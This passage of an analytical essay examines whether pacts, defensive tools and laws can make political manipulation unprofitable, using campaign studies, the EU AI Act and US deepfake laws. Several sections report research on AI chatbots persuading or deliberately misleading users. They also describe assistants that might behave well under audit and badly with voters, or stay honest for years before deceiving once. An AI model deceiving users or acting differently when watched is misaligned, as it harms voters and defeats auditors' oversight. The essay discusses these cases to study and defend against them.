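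Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025), in *A new face of political advertising?*, examined what the parties and their youth organisations posted on Instagram in the last six weeks of the campaign. They identified 68 AI-generated images, none of them labelled.

| Who posted them | AI-generated images | Had the party signed? |
|---|---|---|
| **AfD** | 39 | No |
| **BSW** | 3 | No |
| **CSU** | 8 | Yes |
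| **Other parties** | 3 | Yes |
| **Jusos, the SPD's youth organisation** | 13 | Its parent party had |
| **Other youth organisations** | 2 | Their parent parties had |

Parties that had signed the pact posted only 11 of the 53 images on party accounts, but they broke the labelling rule every time. The pact may have discouraged them from using AI at all, but it is at least as likely that the parties willing to sign were already the least interested in such images.

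Many of these breaches were fairly harmless. One of the Jusos' pictures shows passengers under a slogan demanding punctual public transport everywhere, and a viewer who takes them for real people isn't misled about transport policy. The AfD relied heavily on pictures of ordinary citizens who appeared to support it but didn't exist, and no pact covered these pictures. They are closer to the invented farmers in the hen campaign because they misrepresent who supports the party.

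Breaches were also hard to prove. Geise and colleagues relied on trained people to spot the images after trying two automatic detectors, which gave conflicting results. On a scale where 1 means certainly AI-generated, the suspected images had a median score of 0.77 on one detector and 0.02 on the other. A rival accused on the basis of such tools could plausibly deny the breach.

Vienna's parties tried to deal with disputes and the conduct of their allies in a 2025 agreement for the city's election. Under the text that the liberal party NEOS (2025) published online, each signatory sends one representative to a panel, and any signatory can bring a complaint to it. The parties admit that nobody can fully control what supporters post, but promise to use every legal means they have to get improper material removed. The panel is an improvement on a private talk between party managers. But its members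 come from the parties accusing each other, and the text doesn't say what happens to a party the panel finds at fault.

The results of these pacts fit the conclusion of a study that ANSA reported in October 2024, that voluntary agreements "have not prevented the sharing of political deepfakes". Gillibrand and Ganley, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in European Union Elections*, also point to problems with enforcement and transparency. A pact that doesn't prevent every breach can still reduce the number of breaches, but nobody has measured how many there would have been without these pacts.

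### Can rivals penalise themselves?

Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren attached a penalty to a voluntary promise when they ran against each other for the Senate in Massachusetts in 2012. Brown was the Republican incumbent and Warren was his Democratic challenger. Both expected outside groups to flood the state with attack ads. By law, candidates can't direct such groups, so neither could simply promise that their allies wouldn't run ads.

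In January 2012 Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren, opponents in the Massachusetts Senate race, signed the People's Pledge. If an outside group ran a television, radio or online ad that helped one candidate, that candidate's campaign would give half the cost of the ad to a charity of the other candidate's choice. A group that advertised for Brown would therefore cost his campaign money. Outside groups advertised for him early in the race, and his campaign paid the penalty twice. After that, the big groups largely stayed off the air until the election.

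The pledge didn't require anyone to be honest. An accurate outside ad triggered the same penalty as a false one. The candidates could still attack each other in their own ads, and outside groups could still send leaflets and knock on doors. But this narrowness made the pledge easy to enforce, because the campaigns only had to notice an ad and find out what it cost, not decide whether it was misleading.

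The pledge also depended on both candidates wanting it. When Brown ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014, his opponent, Jeanne Shaheen, proposed a similar pledge and he refused. A candidate who expects more outside help than his rival gives up more by signing, much as the campaign with the weaker case has less to gain from an honest debate.

A much older pact failed because one side denied responsibility for its ally. When the United States recognised the Soviet Union in November 1933, the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, pledged in writing to President Roosevelt that his government would refrain from propaganda aimed at overthrowing the American political or social order by force. It would also restrain organisations under its direct or indirect control, and wouldn't allow groups with that aim to operate from its territory. Roosevelt made a matching promise.

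In the summer of 1935 the Communist International, which coordinated communist parties around the world, held a congress in Moscow where American communists discussed their work at home. The US government protested that this broke the pledge, and the Soviet government replied that it had never accepted any obligations on behalf of the Communist International.

The congress was public, so the breach was easy to see, and the agreement's wording seemed to cover it. But the United States lacked a suitable penalty. It could protest, which did little, or break off relations with a major power, which would have hurt its own interests too. It protested and kept its ambassador in Moscow. A smaller penalty that both governments had accepted in 1933 might have been easier to impose, though Stalin seems unlikely to have complied.

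Missionaries are perhaps the most obvious example of value advocates who have written rules for themselves. In 2011 the World Council of Churches, the World Evangelical Alliance and the Vatican's council for interreligious dialogue issued *Christian Witness in a Multi-Religious World*. The three bodies together represent most of the world's Christians. The document says that Christians who use deception or coercion in mission betray the gospel, and it condemns exploiting people's poverty to win converts. It recommends that churches draw up their own guidelines, but it sets no penalty and appoints nobody to hear complaints.

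Missionaries are supposed to be honest because their faith requires it, whether or not Muslims, Hindus or rival churches do the same, so this isn't really a reciprocity norm. That makes the commitment more stable in one way, since a rival's cheating gives Christians no excuse to drop it and an expected lock-in doesn't change the reason for it. But it gives rivals no reason to be honest too, and it can't do much about a missionary who doesn't feel bound by it. Conversions mostly happen in private, so it is very hard to tell how much effect the document has had.

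### Does the threat of exposure make politicians more careful?

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested a penalty that doesn't need the rival's agreement. Their field experiment, reported in *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), involved 1,169 state legislators in nine US states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a local partner. Before the 2012 election, they sent a randomly chosen group letters warning that a bad rating from fact-checkers could damage a politician's reputation and chances of re-election. A second group got letters that mentioned a study of campaign accuracy but not the risks, and a third got no letters.

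Nyhan and Reifler then counted how many legislators received a negative PolitiFact rating or had someone publicly question the accuracy of their statements. This happened to a little under 3% of those who hadn't received a warning letter and a little over 1% of those who had. The letters therefore cut the risk by more than half, without changing how often fact-checkers checked legislators.

In terms of the repeated game, the letters probably raised the legislators' estimate of q, or reminded them how much exposure could hurt. A pact might have a similar effect by making rivals announce that they are watching each other. But fact-checkers rarely examined state legislators, so the result rests on a small number of cases. Legislators could also have avoided trouble by saying less, or by misleading in ways that fact-checkers don't rate, such as leaving out context. And all of them were public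 figures who hoped to keep their jobs, so the same letter would probably have little effect on someone running anonymous accounts.

### What would a lasting pact need?

Of the five pacts in the table, only the People's Pledge had few parties, visible breaches, a way to control allies and a penalty both sides had accepted in advance.

| Pact | Who promised | Were breaches visible? | What about allies? | Agreed penalty |
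|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European code, 2024** | 10 European and 7 national parties | Partly | Most national parties hadn't signed | None |
| **German agreement, 2024** | 6 parties | Partly | Youth organisations posted unlabelled images | None |
| **People's Pledge, 2012** | 2 candidates | Yes | The candidate they helped had to pay | Half the cost of the ad |
| **Litvinov's pledge, 1933** | 2 governments | Yes | Moscow denied responsibility | None |
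| **Christian code, 2011** | 3 church bodies | Seldom | Left to individual churches | None |

One success over ten months is weak evidence, and a pact against manipulation would be much harder to make work than the pledge was. But the game gives some reason to expect each feature to help. With only two sides, a campaign that suffers from a breach knows whom to blame. q is higher when breaches are visible. If allies can cheat freely, a campaign can gain the 7 extra voters without breaking its promise. And a penalty agreed beforehand works even when an honest side won't retaliate and there is no later round.

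The hen campaigns could copy the pledge fairly closely. Each would publish a list of its accounts and major donors, and leave a deposit with someone both trusted. It would forfeit part of the deposit whenever it or anyone on its list posted a testimonial from an invented person. If the campaigns expected to prove one breach in five, the forfeit would have to be worth at least 35 voters, or £17,500 at £500 of campaign spending per voter.

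Such a pact could work against invented farmers, since the other campaign can check whether the farm exists. Like any forfeit for false claims, it would do much less about private messages and misleading selections of true facts, and it might encourage campaigns to switch to them. The campaigns could agree to give an auditor the records of every chatbot conversation. But a donor who secretly ran another chatbot wouldn't hand over its records, and the campaign it helped might not know the chatbot existed.

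## Can defensive tools make manipulation stop paying?

A defensive tool helps voters resist manipulation and, unlike a pact, doesn't need the rival's agreement. The campaign for the ban could give voters a way to check whether a farmer exists, or voters could find such a tool themselves. Inventing farmers would then win the other campaign fewer votes.

### How strong must a tool be?

In the original game, a lone manipulator takes 12 voters from its honest rival (g) and loses 5 to distrust (c), so it ends up with 7 more voters than if it had been honest. A tool that lowers g below 5 makes honesty the better choice whatever the rival does. To do that, the tool has to cut g by more than 7 voters, or about 58%.

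A weaker tool still helps the honest side. If it halves the gain from manipulation, a lone manipulator gets 51 voters, so manipulating is still worthwhile, but the honest rival gets 39 instead of 33.

A tool that protects trust may also lower c, because voters who can tell real farmers from invented ones have less reason to distrust everybody. If g falls to 4 and c to 1, both campaigns are better off than before, but manipulating still gains a campaign 3 voters on net. A campaign that cares only about its lead over its rival will manipulate as long as g is above zero.

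Tools can also deter manipulators by exposing them. Suppose a tool halves the gain from manipulation and also makes a lone manipulator lose 2 more voters, on average, because people find out what it did. The manipulator then gets 49 voters, when it would have got 50 by staying honest. But an honest campaign facing a manipulator gets 39 and could get 40 by manipulating too. The campaigns are now in an assurance game, where each does better by staying honest only if its rival does the same.

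Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes five AI tools to help people work out what to trust, and expects most of the benefit to come from deterrence. One tool would compile a public figure's past claims, predictions and promises and rate how reliable they had been. Forethought thinks a society can settle into a state where lies are rare and worth investigating, or one where they are so common that nobody bothers to punish them. AI could move a society from the second state to the first by making claims easier to check.

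### Does it help to warn people in advance?

Inoculation exposes people to a weak dose of a manipulative technique so that they resist it later. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating and emotional language. An inoculation doesn't have to mention a particular claim, so it can protect people against a story that nobody has checked yet.

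Inoculation may also just make people doubt everything. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation helped people tell true claims from false ones, but also a reanalysis of inoculation games that found more scepticism and no better judgement. To build a better briefing, they used 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages to identify which techniques misinformation uses and which tend to appear together. Fear, conspiracy and fabrication often appeared together. Their full briefing taught these patterns and reminded people that a persuasive technique doesn't prove a claim false.

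In the test, 749 US adults rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider with the full briefing than without any, which could easily be chance. The gap was 0.42 points wider for claims about unfamiliar topics and hardly changed for familiar ones. The briefing didn't lower belief in true claims. These results are mildly encouraging for the hen campaign, since few voters will know much about farm closures in another region. But people were less likely to finish the longer briefings, so those who did may have been unusually motivated.

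A much shorter warning had a larger effect on persuasion by chatbots. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with an AI that tried to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences explaining that developers and users can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Adding which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference.

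In the hen game, a 48% cut would lower g from 12 to 6.2, so manipulation would still bring a net gain of about one voter. The plausible range for the cut is 37% to 60%, which just includes the 58% needed to eliminate that gain. The true cut may be somewhat larger, because people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, and the experiments count that change as persuasion.

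However, a warning about AI could weaken an honest chatbot as much as a dishonest one. If good evidence would have won the ban 10 extra voters in an honest contest between chatbots, the warning might reduce that to 5. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, but they didn't compare honest persuasion with manipulation. They leave the effect of warnings on beneficial persuasion to future research, and note that warnings may work differently when an AI tries to change factual beliefs rather than political attitudes.

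### How well do crowd-sourced notes work?

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users attach short, sourced corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each proposed note, and X publishes it only if enough people who have usually disagreed with each other find it helpful. Ten thousand supporters of the ban therefore can't publish a note without some agreement from people who tend to rate notes differently.

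Published notes reduce sharing. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62%. According to *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026), notes reduce reposting on both sides of the political spectrum.

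But many notes arrive too late or never appear. *GitSearch* (2026) reports that raters take a median of 17 hours to reach a consensus, and *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) reports that only about 11.5% of proposed notes get published. If a post about a fake farmer would get half its reposts before a note appears, and the note prevents 46% of the rest, then the note prevents only 23% of the total. Notes also can't correct what a chatbot tells a voter in private.

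AI could write notes faster. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones on the same posts. Users who leaned left, right or neither all rated the AI's notes as more helpful on average, though the AI's advantage was smallest on the right. But X published 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. Li and Bakker think this is partly because X made a post available to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI's notes tended to come later and get fewer ratings.

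AI also concentrates note-writing among fewer contributors. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts, and Indicator, a news site, reports that eight bots now write half of the notes. The cross-viewpoint rule still limits what the bots can publish, but their owners have a lot of influence over which posts get corrected.

### Can AI argue people out of false beliefs?

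A note gives everyone the same correction, while a chatbot can respond to each person's reasons for believing a claim. In the conspiracy experiments, a corrective conversation more than reversed the effect of the original manipulation. But the correcting AI had a large advantage because it received the whole earlier conversation and the manipulator's secret instructions (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2026). A hen campaign would usually have neither. It could offer voters a chatbot that answers questions about farm closures, but they would have to suspect something was wrong before they used it.

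Fact-checks from a language model can also make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, according to a 2024 study by DeVerna and others that Guo and colleagues cite.

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticise how researchers test AI counter-arguments. Most trials measure beliefs just before and after a single conversation, so they don't show whether people later check claims more carefully or act differently. The trials also treat the AI as a single treatment, though one short instruction produces a different conversation with each participant. Almost all of them took place in English in rich countries, and the same chatbot might do much worse where it has less local information.

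Wardle and colleagues also read transcripts from the 2024 trial of DebunkBot, a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants got angry. One told the AI to "take a hike", and others thought liberals had programmed all chatbots. Wardle and colleagues worry that these conversations may have strengthened the participants' beliefs or put them off AI in general.

An average drop in belief can hide people whose belief grew stronger. If 80% of people lower their belief by 15 points and the other 20% raise theirs by 5, the average still falls by 11. But angry replies don't prove that anyone's belief grew stronger, and Wardle and colleagues acknowledge that research on such backfire effects is contested. Researchers could check whether more people became surer of the theory after arguing with the AI than after an unrelated conversation.

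The objection to short-term measurement is stronger for some trials than for others. In the DebunkBot trial, the effect lasted at least two months, but in the later political experiments, most of the AI's effect had disappeared after five to ten months. A correction that fades within months might be enough before a vote, but it would do much less to protect a society's values over decades.

### What can provenance records prove?

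A content provenance record, attached to a photo or video, lists where the file came from and how it was edited. A digital signature makes it hard to change the record unnoticed. If the campaign against the ban generated a video of a bankrupt farmer, it would struggle to produce a genuine record showing that a camera filmed the video on a real farm.

Forethought proposes something similar for written claims. A reader could tap on the claim that one farm in ten closed and follow it back through each article to the original survey, with a reliability score for every step. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but warns that AI errors could accumulate along the chain. If the AI judges each step correctly 95% of the time, it judges all the steps in a five-step chain correctly only 77% of the time. The proposal includes arguments and cost estimates but no trial results.

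Provenance also doesn't show whether evidence is representative. Footage from the worst farm in the country could have a flawless provenance record. And if voters learn to distrust anything without such a record, they may dismiss a genuine video from a farm worker who removed the record to avoid losing her job.

### Can a personal assistant guard its user?

A personal AI assistant could watch for all these tricks at once, including those in private conversations. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when a second AI detects manipulation. They tested it on 150 Americans who planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes flattered them, favoured one brand or pretended to have human memories.

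Without a defensive tool, people followed 71.7% of a chatbot's manipulative recommendations. Live warnings that they could dismiss lowered this to 53.7%. Making people write a reply to each warning didn't clearly help, and neither did either of two briefings beforehand. 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, so people seemed to resist manipulation without recognising it.

It isn't clear whether an effect of this size would be enough in the hen game. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so we can't tell how many people would have chosen the recommended options anyway. If nobody would have, the warnings removed only a quarter of the chatbot's influence. If half would have, the manipulation accounted for 21.7 percentage points and the warnings removed 18 of them, or 83%. The warnings pass the 58% mark if at least 41% of the choices would have matched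 the chatbot's recommendations without manipulation.

But the protective assistant might itself manipulate people. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people notice that an assistant keeps misleading them. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In one experiment, an AI argued for either the right answer in all of the first four conversations or the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant was very confident of. The table shows how often it changed their minds.

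| | AI was right four times | AI was wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants saw the correct answers after each conversation** | 67% | 21% |
| **Participants didn't see them** | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers learned to resist the bad adviser. People who didn't see them trusted it about as much as the good one, since the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. In another experiment, people saw an AI get four answers wrong, but it still persuaded 61% of them on the last question, which was one they felt unsure about. Participants also couldn't tell whether the AI had made honest mistakes or was deliberately misleading them.

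A good record can be dangerous too. After participants had seen the AI get four answers right, it talked 67% of them out of a correct answer. A manipulator could run an honest assistant for years, then mislead its users once, just before a decisive vote.

These experiments each took place in a single session, offered no reward for correct answers, and used questions with definite answers. Users of a political assistant may get even less feedback, because nobody can show them the correct answer to how much hens matter.

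### Who checks the assistant?

Open auditing could provide some of the missing feedback. Forethought proposes testing AI systems for bias by swapping which organisation or ideology is behind a claim while keeping everything else the same. An auditor could show a voter's assistant the same misleading statistic twice, once from each hen campaign. An assistant that flags the statistic only when it comes from the campaign for the ban is biased. The auditor doesn't need to know whether a ban is right, so the test works even for disputes about values.

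An assistant could still behave well in tests and badly with voters, so auditors would need to test it in ordinary use, without its developer knowing when. It also helps if the assistant is independent of the chatbot it watches. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a separate model with downloadable weights, which other people can run and test.

Audits help only if people believe the auditor. Forethought expects unreliable speakers to attack any tool that exposes them, and perhaps to build rival tools. Suppose each hen campaign recommends an assistant that flags only the other side's tricks. Supporters of each side would be well protected against their opponents but not against their own campaign. An undecided voter wouldn't know which assistant to believe.

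A tool that both sides endorse would be harder to dismiss. Each campaign could submit examples of the other's manipulation, and the assistant would have to catch both sets. But a campaign that relies on manipulation would probably refuse to take part. Community Notes avoids giving such a campaign a veto by relying on ordinary users with different views instead of the campaigns.

Organised groups can also abuse that system. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports more than 15,000 simulations, in which coordinated raters could completely suppress the helpful notes they targeted while hardly affecting other notes. X would have to detect fake or coordinated raters, much as a forum has to detect fake farmers.

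### What happens when manipulators adapt?

Guo and colleagues tested whether their briefing could help an attacker. They had an AI generate 2,000 false claims, some of them with guidance on which techniques misinformation uses and combines. Simulated readers found the best-guided claims more believable than unguided ones, rating them 2.94 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.68. When the readers had the briefing too, they rated the best-guided claims 0.32 points below the 2.68 that unguided claims had received. The briefing helped the readers more than the attacker in this test, but the readers were AI models and the attacker couldn't revise its claims in response.

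A manipulator could use a public tool to revise its message until nothing triggered a warning. This makes open auditing harder, because whatever auditors publish to earn trust also helps attackers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method but keep changing the test cases. Forethought similarly suggests varying its tests so that developers don't just learn to pass them.

Manipulators could also switch to citing true facts selectively. Forethought describes a tool that would highlight selective quotation, buried assumptions and misleading statistics as people read. At 2025 prices, it would have cost at least $1, and perhaps $100, per hour of reading, but a newspaper could check an article once for all its readers. Deciding which omissions are misleading is harder than checking whether a farmer exists, so such a tool would make more mistakes.

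False alarms hurt honest speakers. In the group that could dismiss the dog's warnings, it barked at an average of 4 of the 18 messages that weren't meant to be manipulative and missed 1 of the 10 that were. If one campaign message in ten were manipulative, a tool with those error rates would flag about 9 manipulative messages and 20 honest ones in every 100, so most of its warnings would be wrong. Voters who believed the warnings would distrust honest campaigns, and voters who noticed the mistakes might start ignoring the tool.

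The wording of a warning can limit this damage. When Guo and colleagues taught Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash about manipulative techniques, it became less likely to accept true claims but no less likely to accept false ones. When they added a reminder that the use of a technique doesn't prove a claim false, the model became more likely to accept true claims and less likely to accept false ones. The researchers didn't detect the same problem in people, but the reminder is easy to include.

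### Will the people who need protection use it?

A manipulator can still target the voters a defensive tool doesn't protect. The table shows how many of the original 12 voters a lone manipulator would still take. If the shared cost stays the same, manipulation stops benefiting the manipulator when that number falls below 5.

| | Half of voters use it | Three quarters use it | Everyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
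| **Tool removes 50% of the gain among users** | 9 | 7.5 | 6 |
| **Tool removes 80%** | 7.2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| **Tool removes 100%** | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Even a perfect tool fails if only half of voters use it. The table also assumes that users and non-users are equally easy to manipulate, which is probably too optimistic. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard were more difficult to persuade, and those people also seem more likely to install a tool for checking arguments. People who rated themselves experts on the subject were no better at resisting.

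Forethought accepts that most people won't look for such tools. It suggests selling them like antivirus software or building them into browsers and social networks. Experts could also use them on everyone's behalf, just as people benefit from weather satellites without looking at the data. A journalist with a good assistant could tell readers that the farmers were invented, even if those readers had never heard of the assistant.

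Building an assistant into every phone would solve the adoption problem, but it would also make the assistant a more valuable target. A small bias might shift few votes if a tenth of voters used the assistant, but it could decide the result if everyone did. The phone's maker would also have to be willing to flag manipulation by its own advertisers.

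## Can manipulation be banned and the ban enforced?

A manipulator can respond to defensive tools by looking for voters who don't use them. A ban punishes the manipulator and, unlike a pact, binds campaigns that never agreed to it.

### How large must the penalty be?

Manipulating gains a hen campaign 7 voters whatever its rival does. Suppose a law sets a penalty worth F voters to the campaign, and a manipulator has a probability q of incurring it. The expected penalty is qF voters, so manipulation stops being worthwhile only if F is more than 7/q. The last column of the table values a voter at £500 of campaign spending, as in the pact with a deposit.

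| Chance of punishment | Penalty must exceed (voters) | In money |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | £3,500 |
| 50% | 14 | £7,000 |
| 25% | 28 | £14,000 |
| 10% | 70 | £35,000 |
| 2% | 350 | £175,000 |

Raising the penalty is easier than catching more manipulators, but it works only on those who can pay. A front group with £10,000 in the bank can lose at most that sum, the equivalent of 20 voters, so no fine will deter it unless the chance of punishment is above 35%.

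Punishing honest campaigns by mistake makes deterrence harder. If courts punish 25% of manipulators but also 5% of honest campaigns, honesty lowers the risk of punishment by only 20 percentage points. The penalty must then exceed 35 voters instead of 28, and at 35 an honest campaign expects to lose 1.75 voters to wrongful punishment. If courts punished both equally often, no penalty would deter manipulation.

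A fine imposed after the vote doesn't change the result. A campaign that cares only about winning would accept almost any fine its donors could cover, so a law meant for such campaigns would have to stop the manipulation before the vote or let a court order a new vote.

### What does the EU's AI Act prohibit?

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the four conditions in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, all of which have to hold:

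- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

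The European Commission's guidelines add that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

Suppose the campaign against the cage ban uses a language model to write posts by invented farmers. The campaign has used an AI system, and the posts are deceptive. The article wouldn't apply if volunteers had written the same posts by hand. The third condition, material distortion, may hold too, because the Act's idea of it resembles the one in EU consumer law, where a practice need only be likely to change an average person's decision.

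The main obstacle is having to show harm. The guidelines recognise physical, psychological and financial harm, and being tricked into voting the wrong way isn't clearly any of these. Future of Privacy Forum cites political profiling as something that could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm. So the article probably doesn't cover most manipulation in an ordinary campaign about values. But the guidelines do apply the rule on subliminal techniques to influence on people's opinions and values as well as their decisions, and an unlabelled deepfake about a matter of public interest could count as prohibited.

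The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, so it could cover an algorithm that tests versions of a web page and settles on tricks nobody chose. It makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company had taken suitable precautions. It also doesn't cover a chatbot that makes things up by mistake if the provider has warned users that this can happen.

The text poses little risk to honest advocates. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the guidelines' description of lawful persuasion, which may appeal "to reason and emotions" but must explain the AI system's objectives and how it works. A chatbot that tells voters it works for the hen campaign and then describes a frightened farmer's real experience should qualify.

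The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give a maximum fine of €35 million or, for a business, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. With a 25% chance of punishment, a €35 million fine would cancel out a gain of up to €8.75 million. However, the Commission also reasons that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because violating them carries the highest fines. A larger fine, F, can therefore lower the chance, q, that anyone has to pay it, and doubling F while halving q leaves the expected fine unchanged.

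Each member state appoints its own authorities to enforce the ban, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. Future of Privacy Forum calls the arrangement "highly fragmented and decentralized". Each member state also decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a government that manipulated its own citizens might escape the penalty. According to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the penalties took effect on 2 August 2025. There don't seem to be any published fines for manipulation yet.

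### What have US states done about AI election ads?

The United States has no federal law specifically about AI-made political ads. In October, Solender (2026) counted four states that prohibit some uses of deepfakes in such ads and 27 more that require disclosure, in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*. A June count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), also totals 31 states but lists only three prohibitions, in Maryland, Minnesota and Texas. Courts had blocked California's and Hawaii's laws by August, leaving 29 in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

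A disclosure law usually lets a fabricated ad run if it carries a label. One ad in Michigan showed a Senate candidate playing a board game with a card that read "Death to America". The ad disclosed in writing and aloud that AI had helped make it, so a typical disclosure law would have allowed it. The prohibitions go further, and Minnesota's applies whether or not the deepfake has a label, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*.

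Many of these laws apply only shortly before an election. Texas bans political deepfakes for the last 30 days, and breaking the ban is a misdemeanour. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) found that one group's AI ads about the Democrat James Talarico had gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June, when the ban didn't apply. A short window still has some use, because most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months, and the same may be true of ads. But early voting in Texas starts 17 days before election day, so the ban protects the first voters for only about two weeks.

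That gap has already caused a dispute. In September, Democrat Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint against Dan Patrick, the state's Republican lieutenant governor, over AI ads that showed her in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". Walker (2026), in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, reports that Goodwin wants the 30 days counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign removed the ads and called them "obvious parody".

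Other candidates have sent warning letters. Lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democrat in Wisconsin, told Representative Derrick Van Orden to stop posting AI videos that made her appear to say things she hadn't. He replied with an AI video of a duck yelling "cease and desist". A similar letter in North Carolina had even less legal backing, because the state has no law against AI in campaign ads. These cases suggest that q was low in 2026, but we can't tell from a few disputes how many campaigns the laws deterred.

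### Why did California's ban fail in court?

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed AB 2839, which banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content. Kohls filed suit the same day, in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

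Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law on 2 October 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present*. A presentation by NCSL, the state legislatures' organisation, says he accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found the law too broad. He compared it to a hammer where the state needed a scalpel. The law exempted satire only if it carried a label, in lettering so large that it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. It also let almost anyone who received a deceptive video sue its maker. Mendez thought replying to false speech with more speech would restrict people less, and he struck the law down permanently in August 2025. A companion law, which would have made large platforms block election deepfakes, was struck down because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

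The ruling leaves room for narrower rules. *Don't California My Arizona*, an opinion piece from the law firm Holtzman Vogel, praises Arizona for protecting candidates from fraudulent deepfakes without restricting satire, commentary or fan videos. One of Arizona's laws lets a candidate ask a court to declare that a recording is fake, which doesn't require the judge to decide whether its political message is fair.

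California and Hawaii have instead turned to laws that aren't specifically about elections. Axios reports that California now requires disclosure of AI-generated images, and that Hawaii has banned deepfakes of people in ads without their consent. A consent rule would stop a campaign from inventing quotes for a real opponent, but it wouldn't stop the campaign from inventing farmers, because there is no real person whose consent it would need.

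### What could Congress do in 2027?

Before the midterms, House Democrats planned to regulate AI in political ads if they won. Joe Morelle, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees federal elections, called it "absolutely" a priority in Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026). His bill would require disclosure but still allow labelled fakes.

Democrats won both chambers but can't pass such a law on their own. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump keeps his veto (Rijo, 2026, *Democrats win Congress*). Overriding it takes two-thirds of both chambers. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the party might attach AI rules to bills that have to pass every year. The plans it lists cover electricity costs, safety testing and companies' liability, but not election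 ads.

Republicans also have reason to be suspicious of a law against AI ads, which would mainly restrict them because their side ran most of the AI ads in the midterms. A law against attributing invented statements to an opponent, with or without AI, would be easier to defend as neutral.

### What happens when a state polices conversion?

Some governments have long banned manipulation in the spread of values by restricting how people may win converts. In 1986 Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, and his wife visited Georgia Kyriakaki at her home in Crete and talked to her about their faith. Her husband, who sang in the local Orthodox church, called the police. A Greek court convicted the couple of proselytism. An appeal court cleared the wife but sentenced Kokkinakis to three months in prison, which he could convert into a fine.

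The Greek law, which dated from the 1930s dictatorship, defined proselytism as an attempt to intrude on someone's religious beliefs in order to undermine them, by inducements, fraud, or taking advantage of the person's "inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naïvety". Much of this resembles a definition of manipulation, but almost any successful missionary could seem to fit it. The appeal court decided that Kokkinakis had exploited Kyriakaki's inexperience and naivety, though one of its judges objected that nothing showed that Kyriakaki, a church singer's wife, was especially ignorant of Orthodox doctrine.

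In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by six votes to three that Kokkinakis's conviction for proselytism had violated his freedom of religion. It distinguished bearing witness to one's faith from "improper proselytism", such as offering material advantages or putting improper pressure on people in distress. The Greek courts had repeated the law's wording without showing what improper means he had used. But the European court didn't object to the law itself, and it never defined improper proselytism precisely.

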